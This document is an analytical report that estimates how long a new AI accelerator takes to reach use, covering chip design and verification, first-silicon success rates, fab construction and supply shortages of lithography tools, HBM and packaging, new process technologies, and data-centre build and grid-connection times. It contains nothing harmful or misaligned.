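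The designers saved time by keeping the chip simple. It ran trained networks but could not train them, and it worked mainly with 8-bit whole numbers. Its control logic, which is hard to design, took up only 2% of the chip's area. The host server sent it instructions, and it came on a card that plugged into servers Google already had. To meet their deadline, the designers also left out support for sparse matrices, which are used in one of the methods that Hooker thought hardware was holding back.

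Through luck or great care, the team also avoided a respin. Sato and Young (2017), in *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)*, quote Norm Jouppi, the project's technical lead, as saying that Google shipped the first silicon "with no bug fixes or mask changes", although it was still hiring the team during the project. A single respin would have stretched the 15 months to about 18. Jouppi (2016), in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, writes that the team had applications running in data centres within 22 days of the first tested silicon.

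Current accelerators are much harder to build than the first TPU, which was a single chip on a 28-nanometre process. AMD's MI455X has 320 billion transistors on 12 processor dies, some of them stacked, made on two newer process generations, with HBM in the same package. Fifteen months is therefore a good benchmark for a simple chip designed by people, but not for a large training accelerator.

### Where the clock starts and stops

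The figure of about 18 months comes from *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* that argues for specialised AI chips on older processes. Its timeline runs from RTL to bring-up, so it excludes architecture and volume production. In *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019), Google's Jeff Dean wrote that projects often take 18 to 24 months, counting from the start of the project to installing the chips in a data centre.

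The longest estimates come from people who sell to chip designers or write about them. An article on the trade site SemiWiki estimates two to three years from concept to first samples and another 12 to 18 months to reach production. Synopsys, which sells chip design software, says in its case study *Neuchips achieves rapid AI accelerator chip development in 18 months* that companies often need three to four years to reach tape-out. Its customer Neuchips, a start-up with about 30 engineers according to Synopsys' *Creating an AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months with Neuchips*, did it in half that time. Futurum Group describes reaching tape-out in 18 to 24 months as fast, which is why OpenAI's nine months for Jalapeño attracted attention.

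| Source | Time | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jouppi and colleagues | 15 months | Start of project | Chips deployed in data centres |
| *Defying Moore* | About 18 months | RTL | Bring-up |
| *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* | 18–24 months | Start of project | Chips installed in a data centre |
| Futurum Group | 18–24 months, if fast | Concept | Tape-out |
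| SemiWiki | 2–3 years | Concept | First samples |
| SemiWiki | 3–4½ years | Concept | Production |
| Synopsys | 3–4 years | Start of project | Tape-out |

Several of these figures are compatible once they cover the same stages. If architecture takes 6 months and the remaining stages take 18 months, as in *Communications of the ACM*, the first working chip arrives after two years, at the low end of SemiWiki's range. If architecture takes 18 months, the total is three years, at the high end. The range for architecture in the table of stages comes from this comparison. If the factory, packaging and bring-up take four months in total, the two-year project tapes out 20 months after the concept, within the range that Futurum Group calls fast.

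The figures from Google and Synopsys don't fit so neatly. Google's are short even though they include installation, which may be partly because Google designs one family of chips for its own data centres and doesn't have to prepare them for outside customers. The Synopsys baseline is long even though it stops at tape-out, but Synopsys sells faster design tools and so has a reason to quote a slow baseline.

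Dean also worked out that chip designers need to predict the direction of machine learning two to five years ahead, because development takes up to two years and a chip has to stay in use for at least three. A team designing for an unproven method would have to make the same prediction with less evidence.

### How often the first silicon works

Siemens, another supplier of design software, has surveyed chip projects with Wilson Research Group since 2007. The surveys cover how many spins, or versions sent to the factory, each project needed to reach final production. Siemens (2016) reported that just over 30% of projects needed only one, which is called first-silicon success. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives 24% for the 2022 survey and 14% for 2024. The figure fell to 5% in the latest survey, Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

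The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that in 2024 the organisers changed how they recruit participants, so the drop from 24% to 14% may partly reflect different people answering. The drop from 14% to 5% does not have that problem, but only 320 participants in Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* worked on chips of this kind (the rest worked on FPGAs), and 5% of 320 is 16 people. The survey covers many types of chip, with strong participation from people working on processors and AI accelerators.

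Companies also differ in how hard they try to get the first version right. Semiconductor Engineering reports that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, and that some companies making chips for their own use budget for respins. First-version success rates have fallen most among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. This group includes the large cloud companies, and an AI developer designing its first chip for a new method would be in a similar position.

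Harry Foster, who runs the study at Siemens, does not think the data identify a single cause. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a chip can fail even when every block has passed its tests, because hardware, firmware, power management and real workloads interact in ways that nobody tested. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that the leading causes of respins in the 2022 survey were, in order, logic errors, analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that 70% of respins involve design errors that follow from changes in the specification. A chip built around a new method would be at risk of such errors, because researchers would probably still be changing the method while engineers designed the chip.

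A respin delays volume production more than it delays the first working chip. A chip with too many faults to sell may still run the programs researchers want to test, perhaps slowly or with some features turned off. OpenAI's Jalapeño samples were running models while the factory made a revised version. So the 5% figure does not mean that 95% of projects get nothing usable back from the factory.

People in the industry often say that verification takes 70% of a project. Siemens' *Part 3* notes that this claim is so common that simply asking participants for the share would produce biased answers. By Siemens' own measure, verification averaged 53% of project time in 2018, according to that year's edition of *Part 8*, and was still roughly half in 2026.

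Both numbers could be about right if one describes calendar time and the other labour. The 2022 Siemens survey found about one verification engineer for every design engineer, and the designers spent 49% of their time on verification. If verification engineers do nothing else, verification takes up (100 + 49)/2, or about 75%, of all engineers' time. Processor projects can have five verification engineers per designer, and the same calculation gives 92%. The headcounts are peaks, so this is only a rough check.

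Despite all this verification, 75% of projects in the 2024 survey were late, compared with about two thirds in earlier years. The 2026 results can't serve as a pre-AI baseline, because Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants already used AI in verification beyond trials, although only 9% had integrated it broadly.

### Annual releases and three-year projects

Nvidia and AMD now release accelerators every year by developing several generations at once, so their yearly releases don't mean that they can design a chip in a year. Tom's Hardware's *Inside the AI accelerator arms race* lists Nvidia's Rubin for 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and a new family called Feynman for 2028. Before Rubin was on sale, Nvidia had already announced how many processor dies and how much memory Rubin Ultra would have. Google overlapped its projects from the beginning. In late 2014,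 while the first TPU was still being manufactured, its engineers decided to build a system for training.

Suppose a company starts a three-year project every January:

| Project | Starts | Chip available |
|---|---|---|
| A | January 2025 | January 2028 |
| B | January 2026 | January 2029 |
| C | January 2027 | January 2030 |

From 2028 onwards, the company releases a new chip every year. Suppose researchers publish an idea in January 2027 that needs different circuits. Project A is two years old and close to tape-out, and project B's engineers are already writing RTL for an architecture they settled months ago. Only project C can use the idea, so it takes three years to reach customers, and two other new chips come out first.

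The number of projects under way equals the number of chips released per year multiplied by the years each project takes, so a company that releases one chip a year and spends three years on each has three projects under way. If it hired enough engineers to start two projects a year, it would have six under way and release a chip every six months, but each chip would still take three years.

If a project accepts no changes after its first day, a new idea takes 36 to 48 months to reach a finished chip, depending on when it comes up, with an average of 42. If architects can still add ideas during the first nine months, the range falls to 27 to 39 months and the average to 33. Starting projects more often shortens the wait for the next project, but not the time from the architects' last decision to the finished chip.

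A stated design cycle can be shorter than the time it takes to design a chip. EVMagz quotes Elon Musk as saying that the design of Tesla's AI5 chip was almost done, that AI6 was in its early stages, and that the company was aiming for a nine-month design cycle. Since the two projects overlap, nine months could be the interval between chips rather than the time each one takes.

Some annual releases are also variants of the previous design. Rubin Ultra has four large processor dies where Rubin has two, and Blackwell Ultra introduced the faster exponential units. If a method needs only a small change to an existing unit, that change might arrive in a variant, sooner than a new architecture would. But we can't tell from release dates how long the change took, because Nvidia may have decided on it well before the original chip went on sale.

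## How long does it take to add factories or a new manufacturing process?

A company with a chip design for an existing process node can use existing factories if it can get a share of the wafers, memory and packaging that other customers are already buying. If it can't, or if no existing production line can make its chip, it has to wait for new capacity. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. By those figures, adding capacity of a kind TSMC already knows how to run takes three to five years.

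### From permit to full output

A company building a fab first needs a site and permits. According to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a modern fab needs a large plot with very little vibration, about five million gallons of water a day and skilled workers nearby. The most advanced fabs also use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. Fabs produce thousands of tons of hazardous waste, so American authorities review them closely. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a 2017 finding by a presidential advisory council that permits for larger projects can take 12 to 18 months.

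Builders then put up the shell and fit out the clean room, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. VerWey estimates that the shell makes up 20–40% of the cost of a new fab. Most of the rest goes to production machines, which the industry calls tools. Companies order tools long before the building is ready because toolmakers have queues too. The most advanced type of lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern, ships in 40 freight containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

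After technicians install the tools, engineers qualify the line by running test wafers until the results match those of the fab where the process was developed. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* says qualifying a line and raising its output can take up to a year, and possibly longer for the most advanced chips, which take more than 1,000 steps to make.

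Engineers also have to raise the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A wafer spends three to four months in the fab, so engineers who change an early step may wait that long to see the effect on finished chips. If each trial depends on the last, they can run only three or four a year. They also run many trials side by side and test wafers partway through, which helps a lot, but slow feedback is still one reason a fab full of working machines needs another year or two to reach full output.

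### Construction times by country

Fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. VerWey calculated this for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology from an industry database of about 635 such fabs. Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, has newer figures that also include time for permits and design. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports them for Taiwan and the United States, and TechSpot adds one for Europe.

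| Region | VerWey: construction start to production | Exyte: permits and design to production |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days (19 months) | No figure |
| South Korea | 620 days (20 months) | No figure |
| Taiwan | 654 days (22 months) | 19 months |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 days (23 months) | 34 months (Europe only) |
| China | 701 days (23 months) | No figure |
| Americas | 736 days (24 months) | 38 months (US only) |
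| Southeast Asia | 781 days (26 months) | No figure |

The average time for American fabs rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s, while the number of new projects fell from 55 to 22. Adding 12 to 18 months for permits to the 2010s average gives 42 to 48 months, somewhat more than Exyte's 38 months. For Taiwan, Exyte's figure is shorter than VerWey's even though it includes more stages. Recent Taiwanese fabs may be faster, or Exyte may be describing projects that went well.

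Exyte blames the American delays on permits and on builders who don't work around the clock. It attributes Taiwan's speed mainly to experience, since contractors who have just finished one fab can move on to the next.

Larger fabs don't seem to take much longer to build. For fabs able to process at least 100,000 wafers a month, VerWey found average build times ranging from 655 days in China to 731 in Taiwan, close to the average for fabs of all sizes. With enough money and access to tools, a company could therefore build more capacity at once without waiting much longer for it. But the ramp-up after production begins would add to these times, and the data leave out extensions of existing fabs, which Samsung and TSMC often build.

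### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, with production planned for 2024. It broke ground in 2021, according to Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026). In 2023 the company postponed production to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers to install the equipment, but it made up some of the delay. Volume production began in late 2024, according to the City of Phoenix, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan. The project took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, including roughly three and a half after ground-breaking.

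| | Fab 1 (4 nm) | Fab 2 (3 nm) | Fab 3 (2 nm and A16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2020 | December 2022 | April 2024 |
| Construction under way | 2021 | December 2022 | By July 2025 |
| Tools start to arrive | December 2022 | Second half of 2026 | September 2027 (planned) |
| Volume production | Late 2024 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | By 2030 (planned) |

News of an "accelerated" schedule can be misleading, as with the second fab, which is still due later than first planned. Allcom's *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans* gives the original date as 2026. By the time NIST, the American agency that managed the subsidy, published its schedule, the date had slipped to 2028. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported in January that TSMC had moved it up to the second half of 2027, and 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a transcript of TSMC's October call, gives the third quarter. If TSMC meets that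 date, the second fab will have taken about four years and nine months from announcement to volume production, slightly longer than the first.

Construction explains only part of the time TSMC's second Arizona fab has taken. *TSMC Accelerates 2nd Arizona Fab Production; Ramp-Up Schedules for Japan, Germany Undisclosed* (TrendForce, 2025) reports that the building was finished by July 2025. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) puts the arrival of the tools in the fourth quarter of 2026, more than a year later. TSMC may have been fitting out the clean room, waiting for tools or waiting for firmer orders, but in each case something other than the building's shell determined the schedule.

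A TSMC executive told Nikkei, as quoted in 3DTested's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*, that after "a painful learning curve" the company knew which local contractors it could work with. So far, what TSMC has learned shows more in its yields and profits than in how quickly it builds. The third fab will get its tools at least 26 months after construction started, compared with less than two years for the first. TSMC also times its fabs to suit demand and tool deliveries, so these intervals may not show how fast it could build if it needed to.

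### What is in short supply in late 2026

Processor fabs had spare capacity in 2025, but most of it was gone by 2026. Wei told analysts in April that supply was very tight and that TSMC would add three 3 nm fabs, although it normally stops expanding a node once it reaches its planned capacity. The company expects volume production at the new fabs in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. By October, 张 reports, it had added a fourth fab to the plan, in Taiwan, for the first half of 2028. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and server processors, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue that quarter.

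**Advanced packaging** is also in short supply. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and that he welcomed a rival packaging technology called EMIB-T. TSMC can sell more wafers if another company packages the chips. TSMC is building packaging plants along with new fabs in Taiwan and Arizona, but it has not published a date when packaging will catch up.

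**Lithography machines** limit how fast anyone can add fabs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which chipmakers need for the finest patterns in processors and memory. ASML (2026) said it had capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to increase that by 30% in 2027, to about 85. It was considering a similar increase for 2028. Three months later it said even these increases would not meet demand. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML was looking for ways to exceed its planned increase for 2028, and that some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. Upgrades to installed machines add some output sooner.

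**Memory** has the longest queue. SK hynix, a leading supplier of HBM, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026), citing SK hynix's October results, reports that customers had asked for more than twice the HBM the company could ship. Its output was effectively sold out through 2029, counting deals still under negotiation. Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (2026) reports that Samsung also expects a long shortage, partly because increasingly complex manufacturing makes it slower to add capacity.

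HBM is probably the tightest of these at the end of 2026, though the evidence comes mostly from companies that gain when buyers fear a shortage. Customers' requests are a particularly poor guide, because a worried buyer may ask several suppliers for the same parts. Wei joked in July that he believed every customer's forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Signed contracts are better evidence, and SK hynix has them for more than half of two years' capacity. Demand could still fall, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the risk that the current investment will end in overcapacity, in which case a newcomer in 2030 might find memory cheap and plentiful.

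Even Nvidia, the largest buyer, seems to be adapting its designs to the memory it can get. According to Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia cut the memory bandwidth of its Rubin systems by 13% so that more of the available HBM would qualify.

### Taking a share of existing capacity

A fab can switch from one customer's chip to another's by swapping the photomasks, without moving its tools or changing its process. A new digital chip on TSMC's 3 nm process can therefore run on the same line as other customers' chips, and its designer only needs to get enough wafers.

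A first large batch of accelerators needs few wafers. Suppose a new accelerator has two processor dies of about 800 square millimetres each, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A standard wafer fits about 60 of these dies. If half of them work, each wafer yields 15 accelerators, and 100,000 accelerators need about 6,700 wafers. VerWey estimated in 2021 that leading foundries like those of TSMC and Samsung could produce roughly 500,000 wafers in five months. At that rate, 6,700 wafers are about two days' output, although each wafer takes months to get through the fab.

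Memory is a bigger problem. If each accelerator has eight stacks of HBM with 12 memory chips per stack, the same order of 100,000 accelerators needs 800,000 stacks, or 9.6 million memory chips, from suppliers that have already promised most of their output. Every accelerator also needs advanced packaging.

Replacing the world's accelerators would take many more chips than running one large training job. Twenty million units would take about 1.3 million wafers, or 13 months of the output VerWey estimated, even if none of it went to phones, ordinary processors or the old accelerators. So one developer could have a useful number of new chips long before they made up much of the total computing power available.

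A company that already buys accelerators or has them made, such as Google or OpenAI, could give part of its own allocation to a new design. It would get fewer of the chips it uses now, but it would not have to find new suppliers. A start-up would have to persuade suppliers to take capacity from other customers or sign for capacity that nobody has claimed. Buyers claim much of that capacity early. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reports that memory makers had largely finished allocating their 2027 output by August 2026.

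TSMC denies favouring some customers over others, but it plans its capacity around their product plans for several years ahead, and a company with an unproven method has no such plans to show. The company would have to commit money before researchers knew whether the method worked at scale. Committing to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be less risky than committing to custom processor wafers, because HBM is fairly standard and other accelerators could use it if the new chip failed, while nobody else could use the wafers. A chip designed without HBM would avoid the memory queue and may also be simpler to package.

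### A new process or a new device

TSMC plans trial production of A14, its next major process, in 2027 and volume production in 2028. In July, Wei said that developing a technology like A14, building the capacity for it and raising output now takes five to seven years. This gives a rough idea of how long a well-funded leader needs for a new process when nothing goes badly wrong. A14 uses a second generation of a transistor type that TSMC already makes, so the estimate excludes the years researchers spent inventing that type and showing that it could work.

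Two technologies that are now in volume production show how long that earlier part can be.

**EUV lithography** took about 33 years to go from the first printed patterns to volume production. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT reported printing the first patterns with this kind of method. Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium with American national laboratories in 1997 to develop it. ASML delivered two early machines to research centres in 2006. Samsung began using EUV in volume production in 2018, and TSMC did so in 2019.

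Much of the delay came from the physics of EUV light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use extremely accurate mirrors instead of lenses. The machine produces the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tiny drops of tin every second. The machines ASML shipped around 2010 had light sources of roughly 10 watts, but chipmakers needed about 250 watts to expose wafers fast enough to make money. ASML reached that level in 2017. Engineers also needed new masks and light-sensitive coatings for the wafers, and a delay in any of these parts held up the rest.

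**Gate-all-around transistors** took 34 years to go from demonstration to commercial production. A transistor is a switch, and its gate controls whether current flows through it. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the current's path, which reduces leakage when the switch is off. A Toshiba team demonstrated one in 1988. In 2017, IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries showed a test chip with a modern version made from stacked sheets of silicon. Samsung began production in 2022 and TSMC at the end of 2025.

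For most of those 34 years, chipmakers didn't urgently need the new transistor. They kept shrinking the flat one, and from 2011 they had the finFET, which wraps the gate around three sides and is easier to make. When they turned to stacked sheets, they had to learn to remove the layers between the sheets without damaging the silicon, then fill the tiny gaps with gate material. Going from the 2017 test chip to production took Samsung five years and TSMC eight. Those times are a better guide to the pace of a serious effort than the full 34 years, although the 2017 chip itself relied on decades of research.

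A company willing to start with a small product can reach the market sooner. In 1995, researchers first got strong effects at room temperature from magnetic tunnel junctions, the storage elements in magnetic memory (MRAM). Freescale sold a four-megabit MRAM chip eleven years later, in 2006. But Samsung started shipping MRAM built into its 28 nm logic process only in 2019, and MRAM still hasn't replaced ordinary memory in accelerators. An analog AI device could follow the same route, with early chips for narrow uses and a long wait before chips are made in large numbers.

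These histories may overstate the wait for a new AI device. EUV required an entirely new machine, while some candidate devices can reuse most of an existing fab. The histories also include long periods when funding was modest or the existing technology was good enough. But they cover only technologies that succeeded, and many devices that looked promising in a laboratory never reached volume production. Including those would make the typical prospects look worse.

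Chipmakers can also adopt the same technology years apart. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel is using the next version of EUV, which prints finer patterns, for some layers of a processor it makes in volume. ASML shipped the first of these machines to Intel at the end of 2023, so Intel took about two and a half years to go from delivery to a volume product. According to 张, TSMC plans to adopt the technology in 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough.

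### What money and better engineering can shorten

Governments could choose to shorten the permit stage, and builders can speed up construction by working around the clock. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, shows what is possible outside Taiwan. Builders started in April 2022, TSMC opened the fab in February 2024, and volume production began that December, 32 months after the start. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about ten months longer from ground-breaking, partly because Kumamoto makes older and simpler chips. TechSpot reports that one very large fab in Taiwan took only about 20 months.

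A company can save more time by building shells before it needs them. The shell is 20–40% of the cost, so the company can pay for it early and wait to buy the tools, which cost more, until demand is clear. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Taiwan, with volume production to start in the first half of 2028. That is at most 20 months, far less than the two to three years plus ramp-up that Wei describes as usual. The comparison isn't exact, because the site may already have been prepared and the start of volume production is not full output. Still, judging by EMSNow's figure, a company with a finished clean room and tools on hand needs perhaps a year to install and qualify them.

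TSMC can also free up capacity without building a new factory. It is converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm chips and moving work among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. This can quickly make room for a new digital chip, but every converted tool leaves less capacity for 5 nm customers.

Money does less to speed up the supply of tools. A rich buyer can pay for an earlier place in ASML's queue, but the number of machines grows only as fast as ASML and its suppliers can expand, and they are already planning increases of 30% a year. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and promised about €1.4 billion for research, partly to speed up EUV. Volume production was still six to seven years away, though the delay may well have been longer without the money.

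Better engineering could help most with yield and process development, where people spend years finding out which changes work. If trials run one after another and each takes three months, a project that needs 20 trials takes five years. Better simulation, or AI that chose trials well, might reduce that to ten trials and two and a half years. Processing wafers faster would also help by shortening each trial. However, simulations are least reliable for new materials and devices, where engineers have the fewest measurements to check them against.

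Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to build his own chip factory, announced in early 2026, is the best current test of how much spending can speed up adding a factory. TSMC's Wei responded in April that there were no shortcuts. 张 reports that by October TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, and that Wei insisted that TSMC operate any plant involved.

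## How long until the chips are running, and what does the whole chain add up to?

Finished accelerators need electricity, cooling and fast links to each other before they can run. Installing them in a hall built for similar machines takes weeks or months. Building a large new data centre takes about one to three and a half years, and its grid connection can take longer than the building. A company that plans ahead can do most of this work while the chip is still being designed, so only the final installation adds to the total time.

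### From empty land to a running cluster

A developer first finds a site and asks the local utility for power. The utility studies whether the grid can carry the load and which lines and substations need upgrading. Meanwhile, builders get permits, prepare the ground and put up the shell, and contractors install transformers, backup generators and cooling equipment. Technicians then bring in the racks, which are cabinets full of servers, connect them to power and coolant, and cable them together so that thousands of chips can work on one training run. In the final acceptance tests, operators run the machines at full load, replace parts that fail and try jobs that use the whole network.

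Epoch AI, which follows construction through permits and satellite images, assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation. That covers fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If the images show no cooling or power equipment by then, Epoch AI moves its estimate to a later date.

The table gives build times for several American projects. Two are part of Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Most of the dates come from Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

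| Site | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (xAI) | 2024 | Launched in August 2024 | 122 days |
| Abilene, buildings 1 and 2 (Stargate) | September 2024 | Running in September 2025 | 12 months |
| Abilene, buildings 3 and 4 (Stargate) | March 2025 | Due in March 2026, not online in June 2026 | At least 15 months |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 2024 | Passed 1 gigawatt (GW) in March 2026 | Under two years |
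| Shackelford County (Stargate) | Third quarter of 2025 | 2 GW planned for the end of 2028 | A little over three years |
| SJC37, Santa Clara (Digital Realty) | Application in 2019 | Empty in November 2025, grid upgrade due in 2028 | About nine years |

Colossus 1 is famous for how fast it was built. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a reported time of 122 days and adds that others had told xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to expect two years. But xAI moved into a former appliance factory in Memphis, so the 122 days don't include putting up a building. Cleanview's 12 months for Abilene also leave out earlier site work, because they start when the walls began going up. Epoch AI dates the first work on the site to the second quarter of 2024, which brings the total to 15 to 17 months.

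The time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years across the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The shortest was xAI's own forecast for its second site, Colossus 2. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the largest sites at under two years from empty land to first operation, which comes before a site reaches 1 GW.

Outsiders can misjudge even when a data center starts running. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that Epoch counted four buildings at Abilene as running in April, then returned to two after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts were in use. Epoch also moved its forecast for the last two buildings from July to November. A data center may also not run steadily once it opens. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems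 with power and cooling equipment.

### Waiting for power

A data centre can wait far longer for power than it takes to build. Fortune (2025) reports that Digital Realty, a large data-centre landlord, applied in 2019 to build one called SJC37 in Santa Clara, California, and that six years later it was an empty shell. GovTech reports that the exterior was finished, but that the city's utility did not expect to complete its $450 million grid upgrade until 2028. A neighbouring 48-megawatt building was also empty and was expected to get power in 2027.

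Santa Clara is an extreme case, but long waits are common. In April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported that grid connections can take five to ten years in many places. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines take about five. According to Cleanview, between 2022 and 2024 the wait for a connection in Northern Virginia rose from two years to as much as seven.

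The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, describes the same problem on a larger scale. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the outlook counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 GW, and that power production and distribution are barely keeping up. According to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026), the outlook lists late grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging as constraints. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney adds that in some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than the market's current peak demand.

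Not all of the projects waiting for a grid connection will be built, and speculative requests lengthen the queues. In Texas, connection requests from large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Some grid operators now ask for larger deposits or give priority to projects that are ready, which should help serious developers more than speculators.

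A developer can also generate its own power. Crusoe, which builds the Abilene site for OpenAI, bought turbines derived from jet engines because standard power-station turbines had lead times of up to seven years. Its first buildings opened fast, but Cleanview puts the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt with the gas plants included, against $9–11 billion for a typical building without chips. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which started at about the same time and uses the grid, reached 1 GW first. This comparison doesn't show which route is generally faster, because Amazon had found a utility with power to supply. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA also doubts that on-site gas is quicker at scale, because turbines are scarce and developers have to install 30–70% more generating capacity than a data centre uses to supply it reliably.

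Analysts disagree about how many data center projects are late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30–50% of the 140 projects planned for 2026 would miss their dates. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, objects that such figures mostly reflect speculative projects where construction had not started. That objection applies less to a satellite study by SynMax, which looked at construction sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, SynMax expects delays of more than three months at about 40% of the sites, though the companies deny it. A three-month delay matters little in a chip project that takes years, but a missing grid connection can matter far more.

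### When new chips can use an existing hall

Operators can avoid most of this delay by replacing old accelerators with new ones. Epoch AI's changelog mentions Meta data centres retrofitted with 129,000 H100s. Epoch AI allows 150 days after a roof is finished, which is a reasonable upper estimate for a swap because a working hall already has power and cooling. Google's first TPU, a plug-in card, was even easier to install.

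Whether a swap is possible depends first on power density. Racks in ordinary data centres use about 10 kilowatts, while an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs uses over 100. A hall with 1,000 ordinary racks has 10 megawatts in total, enough for about 100 Nvidia racks, but its wiring brings only 10 kilowatts to each position and its fans can't remove ten times the heat. Dense racks need liquid cooling, in which coolant flows through metal plates on the chips. The operator would have to add pipes, pumps and heavier wiring, and perhaps strengthen the floor, because one AI rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck.

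Even halls built for AI become outdated. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and expects another fourfold rise by 2027. Data centres are also moving to high-voltage direct current, so a hall that suited one generation of chips may need new electrical equipment for the next.

The network is a separate obstacle. A hall that runs thousands of independent jobs doesn't need the fast links that let chips train one model together. A new accelerator may also connect to its neighbours differently from a GPU. Shan and colleagues describe how each Jalapeño chip divides its links between its own rack and a group of 2,048 chips spread over many racks. An operator replacing GPUs with such a chip would have to replace much of the cabling and switching too.

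Designers can make swaps easier by keeping a chip's power low. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, compared with 900 to 1,150 for each similar-sized processor die in Nvidia's Rubin. A company that wanted to deploy a new method quickly could choose a chip, rack and network that fit its existing data halls, though it would give up some performance.

Replacing the chips in an existing data center saves more time than money. Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. The operator would keep the other $14 billion worth of buildings and equipment but would have to buy new hardware. It would also lose the computing power of the chips it removed. If electricity limits a company's growth, as Shan and colleagues say it limits OpenAI's, installing the new chips means running fewer of the old ones.

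### Which steps overlap

The whole chain takes less time than the sum of its steps, because many run in parallel. The total time depends on the longest sequence in which each step has to wait for the one before. The next table uses the durations found so far, measured from when researchers know which operations the method needs and a company commits money to it. The times for volume production and installation are partly estimates.

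| Step | Months | Has to wait for | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design, up to the first working chip | 24–36 | A settled method | Building fabs and data centres |
| Corrections and volume production | 12–24 | First working chip | Building data centres |
| New fab, including ramp-up | 36–60 | Site, permits and tools | Chip design |
| New data centre of about 1 GW | 12–43 | Site and permits | Chip design and production |
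| Grid connection | 24–120 | Application to the utility | All the steps above |
| Installation and tests | 2–5 | Chips, hall and power | Very little |

If every step in a new chip project takes its longest time, volume production ends at month 60 and installation at month 65. If the company began its data centre only when the chips were ready, the total would be 60 + 43, or 103 months. To finish by month 65, it has to start building by month 22, more than a year before the first chip works. The site could take ordinary GPUs if the new chip failed, which limits the risk of starting that early.

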